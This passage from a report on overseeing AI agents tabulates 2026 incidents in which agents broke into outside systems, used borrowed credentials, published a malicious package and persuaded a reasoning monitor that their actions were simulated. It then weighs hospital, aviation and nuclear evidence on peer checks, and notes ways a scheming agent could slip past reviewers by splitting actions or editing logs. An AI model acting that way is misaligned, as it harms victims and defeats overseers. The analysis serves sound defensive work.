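In each case Claude then found a safer method or asked the user. The first case closely resembles the one in which an OpenAI model posted its results to a public repository, except that OpenAI's staff could act only after outsiders had read the post.

Anthropic chose these successes, and it does not say how many comparable actions the monitor let through. An attentive employee might also have refused all three. Both companies have since tested whether their production safeguards would have caught the summer's break-ins. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its automated reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Anthropic found that auto mode would have blocked two of its three main incidents. A separate type of monitor,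 which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Anthropic's staff made much the same mistake in July.

### Who noticed first

The table lists the agents' early misuse of OpenAI's server and the later break-in at Hugging Face as separate incidents because different people discovered them. Each delay is the time from the start of the misbehaviour until a person or automated system first detected it.

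| Incident | First to notice | Sign | Delay | Harm by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents misuse an internal server, from 8 May 2026 | A team at OpenAI | Notes between agents and forbidden internet access | About two and a half weeks | Breach of internal rules; no serious outside harm known |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | The victim's AI-assisted detection | Several linked security signals | Five days at most | Yes: stolen credentials, data and code |
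| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems, January | Anthropic, searching logs | Signs of internet access in old records | More than six months | Yes: unauthorised access |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | Anthropic, searching logs | Same | Up to almost four months | Yes: access to live data |
| Internal Claude model breaks into a company's application | Anthropic, searching logs | Same | Up to almost four months | Yes: unauthorised access |
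| Claude Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | PyPI's automated security; later Anthropic, searching logs | The package itself; later the run's records | About an hour for the package, up to almost four months for the agent | Yes: 15 systems ran it |
| Agent in AISI's test proposes malicious code, July | Very probably a student outside the project | Hidden malware in the code | Under a day and a half | No serious harm found |
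| Agent acts through a Fedora account, from 7 April | Another contributor | Unexplained changes to bug reports | About seven weeks | Yes: faulty fix merged, related changes released |
| Three actions by Claude inside Anthropic | Auto mode | Action went beyond the request | None | No |

Excluding the three blocked actions, people were the first to detect three of the eight incidents, automated systems detected two, and a deliberate search of old logs uncovered three. The harm had already happened by the time of discovery in six of the eight. The four Claude break-ins should not count as four independent results, because they came from tests by the same partner with the same kind of misconfiguration, and the same investigation uncovered them. If they count as one incident, harm came before discovery in three of five.

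People noticed the agents that left traces where people were already looking, such as a public code proposal, a shared bug tracker or a server that staff used. Neither Demir nor Kaneti was responsible for supervising an agent. The Claude runs left nothing in such a place for Anthropic's staff to notice. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work in a test environment that nobody was watching live, and its full record went unread among more than 100,000 others.

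Noticing misbehaviour also did not guarantee that anyone dealt with the agent. OpenAI's team saw the message board, but the agents still went on to break into another company. PyPI removed a package, and Demir and the developer stopped a piece of malware, but none of them learned who was operating the agent behind it. Outsiders will often be in this position, because they see the effect of an agent's action but not its instructions or its log. A colleague in the same organisation should at least find it easier to work out whose agent it is and tell that person.

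### Incidents that nobody noticed

The table includes only incidents that somebody discovered and published, so it cannot show what share of incidents people catch. Suppose 100 incidents occur, half of them conspicuous and half quiet, and people notice 80% of the conspicuous ones but only 10% of the quiet ones. They will know of 45 incidents, 40 of them conspicuous. Anyone studying those 45 would conclude that misbehaving agents are usually easy to spot, even though people missed the other 55.

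Anthropic's search is a rare example of a company finding incidents it had missed. On 22 July 2026 the company knew of no cases in which Claude had broken into a real organisation during these tests, but four had already happened. It began looking because OpenAI had published an incident of its own. Without that disclosure, the cases might have gone unnoticed for much longer. An organisation with similar incidents but no detailed logs, or no reason to recheck them, would still believe that none had happened.

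After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million records. It filtered them automatically for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is good evidence that Anthropic hasn't overlooked many more break-ins of the same kind. It is much weaker evidence about other misbehaviour, because the filter would have missed, for example, an agent that borrowed a colleague's credential on an internal server without using the public internet.

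Selection bias can also make people look worse at catching misbehaviour than they are. Nobody publishes an incident report when a developer sees that a command would delete the wrong folder and clicks "no". A colleague's question, such as "did you mean to send that?", is not recorded either. Such catches may be common, but the incidents that companies investigate at length tend to be those in which every earlier check failed.

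## How well do peer checks work in hospitals, nuclear plants and cockpits?

Nuclear plants, hospitals and airlines tell staff when and how to check a colleague's work, and researchers have measured some of the results. The US Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009) carefully defines several of these checks. The department took its approach from commercial nuclear power, where operators had found the practices useful. It still listed the handbook in April 2026.

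### Three checks from the nuclear industry

*Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018) quotes the handbook's definitions. The simplest tool is the self-check, which a worker does alone. For example, a technician who has to close one of a row of similar valves thinks through the action and its expected result before touching the valve, and afterwards confirms that the result occurred.

In peer-checking, a colleague who knows the job joins the technician at the valve. Both do the self-check at the same time, and the technician turns the valve only after they agree that it is the right valve and the right action. The colleague is there to prevent a slip, and may see a hazard that the technician is too absorbed in the task to notice.

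In concurrent verification, two people also stand at the valve together, but the check is more formal. Each person separately confirms the valve's position before, during and after the change. The handbook reserves this check for cases where a wrong position would later cause harm.

In independent verification, the second person arrives after the technician has moved the valve and determines its position for themselves. The handbook requires this separation in time and distance, which makes it harder for the verifier to pick up the technician's assumptions.

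The choice between them depends largely on how quickly an error does damage. Independent verification finds errors after they happen, so it helps only if the plant can tolerate an error until someone finds it. If a wrong move does harm at once, the second person has to be there before it is made. Watson and Sides report that people often confuse checks that prevent errors with checks that reveal them.

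The handbook also warns against using peer-checking to replace the technician's self-check rather than add to it. A technician who grabs the nearest valve because a colleague is watching has skipped the self-check, leaving only the colleague's check. Independent verification fails in a similar way if the verifier watched the work or the technician told them what to expect.

There is hardly any controlled evidence that these tools work. Watson and Sides looked for studies of whether they work and found none. Their consultancy also supported a safety review at a British nuclear site, where people often failed at the checks. Two-person checks had become a superficial routine, and operators also took other safety checks less seriously, including independent verification. Some staff relied on the other person to spot errors, and some hesitated to question a superior. Watson and Sides give no failure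 counts, and they were presenting their own method for improving such checks. A nuclear plant's good safety record can't show whether the checks work either, because plants also use engineered barriers, training and alarms.

### Double-checking medicines on the ward

Hospitals provide much better data. Many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it, and an observer can compare the dose with the prescription. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021) is the largest study to separate independent from primed checks. Trained observers shadowed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared each one with the patient's records. Any departure from the prescription, the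 manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error, except wrong timing.

Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did one for 36 (1.0%). For 3,296 (92.5%), they did a primed check, in which one nurse gave the other information about at least one step, such as the name of the drug. The other 231 (6.5%) had an incomplete check or none.

| Double-check | Doses | Errors per 100 doses | Doses with potential for moderate or serious harm |
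|---|---|---|---|
| Required and done | 3,332 | 72 | 11.3% |
| Required but incomplete or missing | 231 | 71 | 13.4% |
| Optional and done | 416 | 29 | 7.5% |
| Optional and incomplete or missing | 1,161 | 37 | 6.6% |

There were 72 errors per 100 doses, but some doses had several, so about 40% of doses had at least one. Where the policy required a double-check, doses that got one had almost the same error rate as doses that didn't. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, Westbrook and colleagues estimated that a double-check reduced the odds of an error by 11%, but the uncertainty ranged from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. A modest benefit is still possible. Nurses may also have skipped the check when a dose looked easy, which would make checking seem less useful than it is.

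The optional checks look better. When nurses chose to double-check a medicine that didn't require it, the odds of an error were 29% lower, mainly because they made fewer dose errors. Only 7 of those 416 checks were independent, so independence can't explain the difference. Nurses with less than two years' experience were the most likely to ask for an optional check. Perhaps a nurse who asks because she is unsure of a dose gets more attention from her colleague than one who asks because the rules say so. But nurses who were doing two things at once were less likely to ask, so calmer conditions could also account for some of the gain. The share of doses with potential for moderate or serious harm was no lower with optional checks.

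Each double-check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Across the hospital, that came to roughly 133 nurse-hours a day and A$2.7 million a year, not counting the time nurses spent looking for a colleague to do the check.

The problem in Sydney arose despite a clear policy, which told nurses not to share details of the medicine, explained why, and included a flow chart. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts. Of these, 63% required the check to be independent, but only 26% explained how to do that or why it mattered. Among 48 medication safety officers who answered a survey, 4% said that practice always followed the policy. One officer described nurses asking "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask "what is this?"

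*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* found that second checks in the children's wards it studied were likewise "largely performative", with the first nurse leading the second through each item. Hospital records would not reveal this. Two signatures show that two nurses took part, but *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* points out that they don't show whether the second nurse checked independently.

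### Catching planted errors

Simulations with planted errors directly measure how often checks catch mistakes. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) tested 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses on a simulated patient. The pairs were randomly assigned, so that both nurses had to check the drug in 21 pairs and only one did in the other 22. Each pair faced a wrong dose and a wrong drug.

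| Planted error | Caught with a single check | Caught with a double-check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 9% | 33% |
| Wrong drug | 54% | 100% |

The nurses could spot the wrong drug by reading the label on the vial, but to catch the wrong dose they had to work out the correct one from the patient's weight. Two thirds of the pairs of nurses missed the dose error. In some pairs, the first nurse was worried and the second wrongly reassured her.

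The experiment was small, and the confidence interval for the dose error is consistent with no effect. The design was also flawed, because the pairs assigned to double-check gave insulin while the single-check pairs gave midazolam, a sedative. Nurses learn to be wary of insulin, so the difference in drugs may account for some of the difference in results.

A larger simulation from Westbrook's group, published in March 2026, avoided that problem by having the same nurses work under both arrangements. In 41 two-hour sessions, pairs of nurses from two children's hospitals prepared sets of medicines containing planted errors, sometimes with a single check and sometimes with an enforced independent double-check. The researchers randomised the order. The nurses had 640 chances in total to catch an error.

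| Nurses | Errors caught with a single check | Errors caught with an independent double-check |
|---|---|---|
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |

Overall, the independent double-check cut the share of errors that went undetected from about 34% to 22%. It more than halved misses among experienced nurses but did not reduce them among newer nurses, apparently because newer nurses checked less carefully when they knew a colleague would check too. The double-check added about five minutes to each set of medicines.

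Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, uses this trial to argue that hospitals should stop requiring double-checks. She writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors when they checked in pairs than when they checked alone. That figure probably describes each nurse's individual performance, since the pairs together caught more. Her practical objection is stronger. The nurses overwhelmingly said they could not do independent checks like these on a busy ward.

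### What the wider evidence supports

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed research published up to October 2018. They included 13 studies and rated three as good. One reported only how often nurses followed the rules. The other two were the experiment by Douglass and colleagues and a Finnish study of 1,058 doses. In the Finnish study, the odds of an error were 56% lower after a double-check. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients. Koyama and colleagues found little compelling evidence that double-checking reduces errors.

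Two randomised trials on real wards don't settle whether double-checking reduces errors, because both had trouble counting them. One, published in 1992, covered 129,234 doses on Australian wards for older patients and recorded 2.1 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 3.0 with single checking. It relied on staff to report some types of error. The Sydney observers later saw 72 errors per 100 doses. The patients, medicines and definitions were different, but a gap that large suggests that the 1992 trial missed most errors. The other trial, of insulin injections, relied on anonymous self-reports in the double-check group but searched patients' records in the single-check group, so double-checking was likely to look better whether or not it worked.

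*Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (Konwinski, Steenland and colleagues, 2024) examined what happened when an American unit stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, reported errors, deaths and length of stay did not rise. This makes large harm less likely, but the same difficulty applies here, because staff can't report an error that nobody noticed, and removing a check could make errors harder to notice. Deaths and length of stay don't depend on reporting, but both have many causes besides medication errors.

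### The case for fewer, better checks

In *Independent Double Checks* (2019), the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, advises against requiring a double-check for every high-risk medicine or every child. It recommends a few properly independent checks at the most dangerous points, which is not how most hospitals double-check. According to ISMP, independent double-checks can catch up to 95% of errors, which would reduce an error rate of 10% to 0.5%.

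The 95% figure comes from pharmacy studies, in which a second person compares a finished product with an order, often in a quieter room and as a main part of the job. Other studies that ISMP cites found much lower rates. A second check caught 58% of drug errors in a review of anaesthesia, and 33% of the dose errors in the experiment by Douglass and colleagues. Catching 33% of errors lowers a 10% error rate only to 6.7%.

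ISMP also cites a simulation in which second nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with a general checklist and 80% with one with instructions to verify the patient's identifiers. Telling the second person exactly what to compare may therefore improve a check more than adding another person.

The 2026 trial supports ISMP's claim that properly independent checks can work, at least for experienced staff. There is less evidence that doing fewer checks makes each one better. No trial has compared wards that do few double-checks with wards that do many. The lower error rate after optional checks in Sydney offers some support, but nurses chose when to do those checks and almost always primed them. ISMP's advice may be sound, but hospitals have struggled to make checks independent, even with a detailed policy.

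ISMP's supporters and critics also disagree about a small experiment by Douglass and colleagues. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* says that both good studies of effectiveness, including this one, favoured double-checks. Koyama and colleagues describe the experiment as showing no significant association. The results did favour double-checks, but the reviewers are right that 43 pairs are too few to measure the effect with any precision.

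Both sides accept that even an independent check will miss some errors. A confusing label can mislead both nurses, and Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020) note that both may be working in the same noise. ISMP therefore prefers barcode scanners for confirming the drug, dose and patient, and would reserve the second nurse's check for problems such as a wrongly programmed infusion pump.

### Two pilots watching each other

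In an airliner, one pilot flies while the other monitors the aircraft and the first pilot's actions. For the NASA study *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman sat in the cockpit on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and wrote down every departure from procedure he could see, however small. He recorded 899, about 15 per flight. The crews caught and corrected, or at least discussed, 18% of them.

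Most of these deviations were minor. Pilots perform so many steps on a flight that they probably got well under 1% of them wrong. On the flights where the researchers assessed consequences, 89% of the deviations had no visible effect, but 9% left the aircraft in a state it should not have been in, such as at the wrong speed or with a system set incorrectly.

The average conceals very large differences between types of deviation.

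| Deviation | Recorded | Caught or discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong setting on the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 14 (78%) |
| Failure of coordination between the crew and air traffic control | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Aircraft system set up incorrectly | 62 | 32 (52%) |
| Required callout late or missing | 211 | 12 (6%) |
| Checklist used to set the switches, when it should confirm settings already made | 48 | 1 (2%) |
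| Required verification left out | 113 | 1 (1%) |

Crews caught most deviations that soon produced a visible result or a question from someone else, but they almost never caught a skipped check. If a pilot doesn't verify a switch that happens to be in the right position, nothing goes wrong and nothing reminds anyone of the omission. Pilots can therefore drift into careless checking for years without feedback.

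The 18% also doesn't measure how much pilots notice. In earlier simulator studies, pilots who hadn't challenged an error most often explained that they had seen it but thought it too minor to mention. The next most common reason was that they had missed it. When monitoring, captains caught 27.9% of the other pilot's deviations, while first officers, who are junior to them, caught 12.1%. In the simulator studies, captains tended to give commands, whereas first officers hinted.

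The monitoring pilot's silence was more worrying during the approach to landing. On 11 of the 60 flights, the aircraft's speed, height or set-up fell outside the airline's limits, and the monitoring pilot left out required warnings. Eight of those crews continued past the point where the rules required them to break off and try again. All eight brought the aircraft within limits before touchdown, although one did so only 200 feet above the ground and landed too far along the runway.

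Some of the deviations Berman listed were sensible in the circumstances, such as delaying a callout to listen to a controller, so crews had no reason to correct them. Dismukes and Berman cite higher figures from other researchers. Crews caught 36% of errors in an audit of airline flights, and detected and dealt with 63% in a simulator study. Both studies probably left out many of the trivial deviations that Berman recorded.

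None of these studies shows how much the second pilot adds, because airlines don't fly the same routes with one pilot for comparison. Two experiments compared pairs with individuals on the narrower task of monitoring automation, and the pairs detected no more autopilot failures, according to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. Halligan and colleagues also cite a review of two-person checks in aviation and the chemical industry that found no improvement in error detection. A second pilot is still valuable for other reasons, such as sharing the work and taking over if the first falls ill.

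### What carries over to AI agents

A nurse checks a syringe against a prescription, a technician checks a valve against the procedure that names it, and a pilot checks the altitude against the one assigned. Some of an agent's work can be checked in almost the same way. If a developer has listed the files that an agent may change, a colleague can compare that list with the record of changes.

Overreach is harder to check this way because often nobody has written down the right answer. The instructions in the borrowed-credential case did not say which account to use, so a reviewer would have nothing to compare the login with. An organisation that wants colleagues to catch overreach has to write the equivalent of a prescription beforehand, listing the accounts, folders and recipients that the task requires.

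Priming is likely to be at least as common in reviews of AI agents as it is on hospital wards. An agent usually finishes with a summary of what it did, and a reviewer who starts there is primed like the nurse who hears "can you check this morphine?" The reviewer could instead start with the server's records, work out which account made the change, and only then read the agent's explanation. The nuclear practice of separating the verifier from the work in time and distance is easy to copy with software, since the logs are still there the next day. But a later check can't stop an agent from deleting a database, so for actions like that the second person has to look beforehand, as in peer-checking or concurrent verification.

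The results from hospitals and cockpits are weak evidence of how well peer checks detect concealed harmful action. A nurse who asks for a double-check normally wants her colleague to find any mistake, and hands over the vial, the syringe and the chart. An agent with a concealed aim may choose what to show the reviewer, or divide a harmful action into steps that each look routine. If experienced nurses miss 17.5% of planted errors when both nurses are trying to find them, reviewers will probably miss more when the agent they are checking is trying to mislead them.

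Rank may be less of an obstacle when people check agents, because a junior developer need not worry about embarrassing an agent. But people can still give in to one. The Fedora maintainer objected to a faulty fix but merged it after the agent kept producing justifications, much as some nurses in the experiment by Douglass and colleagues accepted a colleague's reassurance.

The time spent on each check transfers least well to AI agents. Claude Code takes about 10 actions per instruction on average. If a colleague spent 6.4 minutes on each action, as the Sydney nurses did on each dose, checking a single instruction would take more than an hour. Organisations can check only a small share of an agent's actions this closely, so they have to choose which ones.

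## How much does a second check add when the first has failed?

An organisation that finds one check too unreliable will often add another. If each of two reviewers misses 10% of an agent's harmful actions, multiplying the two rates gives a combined miss rate of 1%. That figure is right only if the second reviewer is as likely to catch an action that the first missed as any other harmful action. The US Department of Energy used reasoning similar to this multiplication in its standard on independent verification, DOE (1993), where it argued that any operator can make a mistake, but two operators are unlikely to make the same one independently.

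The chance that both reviewers miss an action is the chance that the first misses it, multiplied by the chance that the second misses it *given that the first did*. That second number is usually higher than the second reviewer's ordinary miss rate, because actions that got past the first reviewer tend to be harder to catch.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 harmful actions, of which 900 are obvious and 100 are subtle. Two reviewers check them without speaking to each other or seeing each other's verdicts. Each misses 2% of the obvious actions and 82% of the subtle ones, for a total of 100, or 10%. Both reviewers miss about 68 of the same actions, nearly all of them subtle, rather than the 10 expected from multiplying their overall miss rates. The second reviewer therefore catches only about a third of what the first one missed. Real flaws can vary this much in how hard they are to spot, as the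 planted defects did in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

### What one checker is likely to miss

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants have dealt with this problem for decades. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out a method for estimating how often human error disables a plant's safety equipment. Its name is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP. The final edition appeared in 1983, and Boring and Gertman (2016), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course*, describe THERP as the most widely used method of its kind. The 1980 draft gives these estimates for a person who checks someone else's work:

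| Type of check | Estimated chance of missing an error |
|---|---|
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | 10% |
| Routine check without written material | 20% |
| Unusual, short-term check, such as a supervisor watching a novice | 5% |
| Hands-on check that involves taking a measurement | 1% |

These figures are largely expert judgement. Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants. They kept the 10% from an earlier reactor safety study because they found no data that justified changing it. They doubled it for checks without written material, where oversights are more likely, and halved it for unusual checks, because they expected people to be more alert. They also drew on their experience of weapons production and on studies of factory inspectors, who found 30% to 90% of defects. Their uncertainty ranges are wide, from 5% to 50% for a routine check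 with a checklist and from 10% to 90% for one without.

GRS, a German reactor safety organisation, later compared 79 of THERP's items with operating experience and found good agreement overall. This is some evidence for the method as a whole, but it doesn't establish that the estimates for checkers are right.

The estimates are probably too optimistic for people checking AI agents. They assume the checker can see the error directly, but judging whether an agent has overreached often takes interpretation. The factory inspectors also did worst when defects were rare, when they inspected passively and when they had to look for several types of defect at once. All three conditions apply to someone approving an agent's commands. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands. The calculations below still use 10% because it is the handbook's standard figure and keeps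 the arithmetic simple.

### Five levels of dependence

THERP estimates what a second check adds by taking the second checker's ordinary failure rate, *N*, and adjusting it upwards to *N'*, the chance that the second check fails when the first has failed. The analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence, which determines the size of the adjustment.

| Dependence | Formula for *N'* | *N'* when *N* = 0.1 | Errors that both miss, out of 1,000, if the first checker misses 100 |
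|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.10 | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 | 0.145 | 15 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 | 0.229 | 23 |
| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 | 0.55 | 55 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100 |

Each formula raises *N* by a fraction of its distance from 1, the value at which the second check is useless. The fraction is one twentieth for low dependence, one seventh for moderate dependence, and one half for high dependence.

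Swain and Guttmann chose these fractions because they gave believable answers, rather than from measurements. They had also tried spacing the levels evenly between zero and complete dependence, but this greatly overstated the effect of low dependence. For two tasks that each fail 1% of the time, it raised the chance of both failing from 1 in 10,000 to 25 in 10,000. A logarithmic scale made double failures so rare that analysts would have underestimated human error. Boring and Gertman still teach the same formulas as part of SPAR-H, a simpler method published in 2005.

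According to the formulas, making the second reviewer more independent can help far more than finding a better one. Under high dependence, replacing a reviewer who misses 10% of errors with one who misses 1% lowers *N'* only from 0.55 to 0.505. Keeping the original reviewer but reducing the dependence to low brings it to 0.145. Even a reviewer who ordinarily misses 30% of errors would do better under low dependence, at 0.335, than the one who misses 1% would under high dependence.

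The 2026 hospital simulation offers a rough test of the formulas. Nurses missed 33.7% of planted errors with a single check, so they should have missed about 11% with two independent checks. They actually missed 22.3% with a double-check, as if the second nurse had missed 66% of the errors that got past the first. The formula for high dependence predicts 67%. The close match is partly luck, because the same calculation gives 48% for experienced nurses, which is close to moderate dependence. Newer nurses missed more errors with a double-check than with a single one, which is worse than even the formula for complete dependence predicts. The calculation can't separate errors that were hard for both nurses to spot from errors they missed because they checked less carefully in pairs.

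### Choosing a level

There is no fixed rule for choosing between low, moderate and high dependence. Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to assume more dependence when two tasks are close together in time or place, when they serve the same function, and when the people involved have similar training, status and responsibilities. An analyst who can't decide between two levels should use the higher one.

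By default, they assume high dependence between two people who do a job together, one acting and the other reading out the steps and checking. They make the same assumption when several people check one person's routine work in turn, and they give no credit for any checker after the second. A companion guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assumes that people in a control room will tend to follow the shift supervisor's line of thought, so it treats a crowd as no more useful in an emergency than three licensed operators. A company that has four engineers check an agent's work in turn should therefore not expect four times the protection, especially if a senior engineer has already approved it.

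### What links a reviewer to an agent's work

The agent itself often does the first check of its work. It runs tests, looks over the result and reports that the task is complete. A person then does the second check. THERP predates AI agents, but Swain and Guttmann's example about tax returns applies well here.

If a customer gives an accounting firm a false but believable record of expenses, the firm's calculations depend completely on that record, and the firm can't detect the error, whether it was an honest mistake or deliberate. If the customer and the firm each prepare a return from the same record, their arithmetic mistakes are independent. If one person prepares a return alone and then adds up a column again in the same direction, the second attempt has high dependence on the first. Adding in the opposite direction reduces this to low dependence. Some dependence remains because a badly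 written 3 may look like an 8 both times.

Reviewers of an agent's work can become dependent on it in four main ways.

**They read the agent's summary instead of its logs.** A reviewer who does this is in the same position as the accounting firm. If the summary leaves out the switch to a colleague's account, the reviewer won't find it, however carefully they read.

**They see the same incomplete record.** The agent and the reviewer may both rely on a test that doesn't cover the fault, or on a log that shows a script ran but not which files it changed. Swain and Guttmann describe a technician who calibrates three settings with the same test equipment. If he had a separate 1% chance of getting each setting wrong, he would get all three wrong about once in a million. But if he had a 1% chance of setting up the equipment incorrectly, that one mistake would affect all three. Even if he became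 suspicious 90% of the time when the second setting also needed adjusting, he would still get all three wrong once in a thousand.

A reviewer who has already heard what the agent did knows what to expect, so their check is primed, as most of the Sydney nurses' checks were. Swain and Guttmann note that a checker who believes the other person's work is reliable will often fail to see an error in plain view.

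**They share the agent's misunderstanding of the task.** If "remove old accounts" could mean accounts that are closed or accounts that nobody has used for a year, the agent and the reviewer may both choose the wrong meaning. Better logs won't help, because every deletion will look correct to the reviewer. In the tax example, waiting a day is enough to make the check of the arithmetic independent, but the person will probably still interpret an ambiguous instruction the same way.

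Separating the reviewer from the work in time and distance, as the nuclear industry recommends, deals with only some of the dependence between the two checks. Watson and Sides say that an independent checker should also use different sources of information. They compare two pairs of operators who must confirm that it is safe to move hazardous material. In one pair, each operator carries out all the checks separately, at different times. In the other, one operator does the checks while the second watches, which is less reliable even though it also involves two people.

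### The same reviewer, checking in two ways

Suppose a company asks an agent to find and cancel duplicate supplier invoices. The agent sometimes cancels a genuine invoice because a supplier has charged the same amount for each of two separate deliveries. A reviewer in the finance department ordinarily misses 10% of such errors. Suppose also that the agent's own check has already missed 100 wrong cancellations.

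At first, the reviewer opens the agent's report, which lists each cancelled invoice beside the one it supposedly duplicates. She compares the supplier names and amounts, which match because the agent used them to pair the invoices. She is repeating the agent's reasoning on facts the agent selected, so it is reasonable to assume high dependence. At *N'* = 0.55, she misses 55 of the 100 errors.

She then starts exporting the original invoices and delivery records from the accounting system before she opens the report. She works out for herself which invoices are duplicates and compares her list with the agent's. Two deliveries on different dates now stand out. Some dependence remains, because a delivery that nobody recorded would mislead both her and the agent. If the dependence is now low, *N'* falls to 0.145 and she misses about 15 errors instead of 55, even though she is no more skilled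 or attentive than before.

The second method takes longer. If it takes four times as long, she can either read the report on every cancellation or spend the same time reconstructing a quarter of the cancellations. Reading every report catches 45 of the 100 errors, while reconstructing a random quarter catches about 21. Reconstruction catches more only if she can tell where the errors are likely to be. If she can pick a quarter that contains 60 of them, such as the cancellations for suppliers who deliver every week, she catches about 51.

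Reconstructing a small random sample is still worthwhile because it helps the company estimate how many errors its usual reviews miss. The company can compare the errors the reviewer finds in the sample with those she found by reading the report. Swain and Guttmann prefer real data, where available, to their own formulas. Anthropic's experiment with testers already lets us measure the dependence between people and automated monitors directly.

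### Where the method breaks down

*Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) shows that THERP's formulas can break the laws of probability. Suppose the first reviewer misses 60 of 100 harmful actions and the second misses 10 of the same 100. The second reviewer can have missed at most 10 of the 60 that the first missed, or 17%. But if 10% is used as *N* in the formula for high dependence, the result is 55%, or 33 of the 60. The problem arises because Swain and Guttmann define *N* as the failure rate of a check that no other task influences, but a company will usually measure how often its reviewers miss things in practice. That measured rate may already include the effect of dependence, in which case the formula counts it twice.

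Herberger and Boring also object that THERP leaves out negative dependence, in which one failure makes the next less likely. Swain and Guttmann knew about it but considered it rare in nuclear plants. It may matter more with agents, because a reviewer who sees that an agent tried a forbidden command six times before finding a way around the block has good reason to examine the rest of its work more closely.

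The most serious limitation is that Swain and Guttmann designed the method for honest mistakes, especially slips in routine work. The definition of human error that Boring and Gertman teach explicitly excludes malevolent behaviour. An operator who leaves a valve open by mistake doesn't choose the valve that the inspector is least likely to check, but an agent with a concealed aim might choose the actions that its reviewers are least likely to catch. In the earlier example with obvious and subtle actions, each reviewer missed 10% overall. An agent that took only subtle actions would get past each reviewer 82% of the time and past both 67% of the time, even though the reviewers were just as careful as before.

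An agent can also undermine the reviewer's independence. If it can edit the logs, or do the harmful part of its work where nothing records it, a reviewer who reconstructs the result from those logs is in the same position as the accounting firm with the invented expenses. The company may assume low dependence and expect her to miss 15 of 100 harmful actions when she could miss nearly all. She needs records that the agent can't alter, and sometimes she needs more than one. In the case of the borrowed credential, the server's list of logins would show the colleague's account but not who was using it, so the reviewer would also have to look up which machine the login came from.

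## What does a two-person rule prevent, and how does it fail?

Most of the checks described so far work only if a reviewer spots something wrong. A two-person rule also blocks an action until a second person takes part.

The rule stops anyone who acts alone, whether a thief, a blackmail victim or someone careless. It does much less against two people who make the same mistake or want to do the same forbidden thing.

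### The rule for nuclear weapons

The best-known two-person rule is the one the US armed forces use for nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires "at least two authorized persons" to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows otherwise. Both must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures in the task, so a guard who doesn't understand a technician's work can't serve as the second person.

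The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) requires each member of a two-person team to have training, a certificate of personal reliability and a commander's authorisation. It also requires anyone who sees a wrong step to act at once to stop it. Two people with only interim certificates may not form a team, and an unqualified visitor needs two qualified escorts. Some doors at missile sites have two combination locks, and nobody may know both combinations. In missile silos, the launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*.

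A violation of the two-person rule occurs whenever a lone person has had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if no tampering occurred. A company could apply the same standard to software by counting the accounts that could have released a password on their own, rather than waiting for misuse.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) also bars staff from joining a two-person team with access to a nuclear weapon if they have access to secrets about how someone might set one off without authorisation.

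In the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), the two-person rule was meant to ensure that a lone individual "cannot perform" a wrong act. The current, more realistic aim is to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act.

### How six warheads left Minot

In August 2007, Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota was sending retired cruise missiles to Barksdale in Louisiana, after removing their nuclear warheads. A B-52 bomber carried the missiles on two pylons, six under each wing. On 29 August, a crew collected one pylon of missiles without warheads and one whose six missiles still had them.

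The mistake began when staff replaced one of the planned pylons with another whose parts were closer to expiry, according to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008). They recorded the change in the movement plan but not in the documents they used every day, so the crew went to fetch a pylon that nobody had prepared. Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation Concerning an Unauthorized Transfer of Nuclear Warheads* found that staff relied on informal slides instead of the printed schedule and "trusted each other, but never verified the information they received".

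Four groups at Minot then had to check what was inside the missiles.

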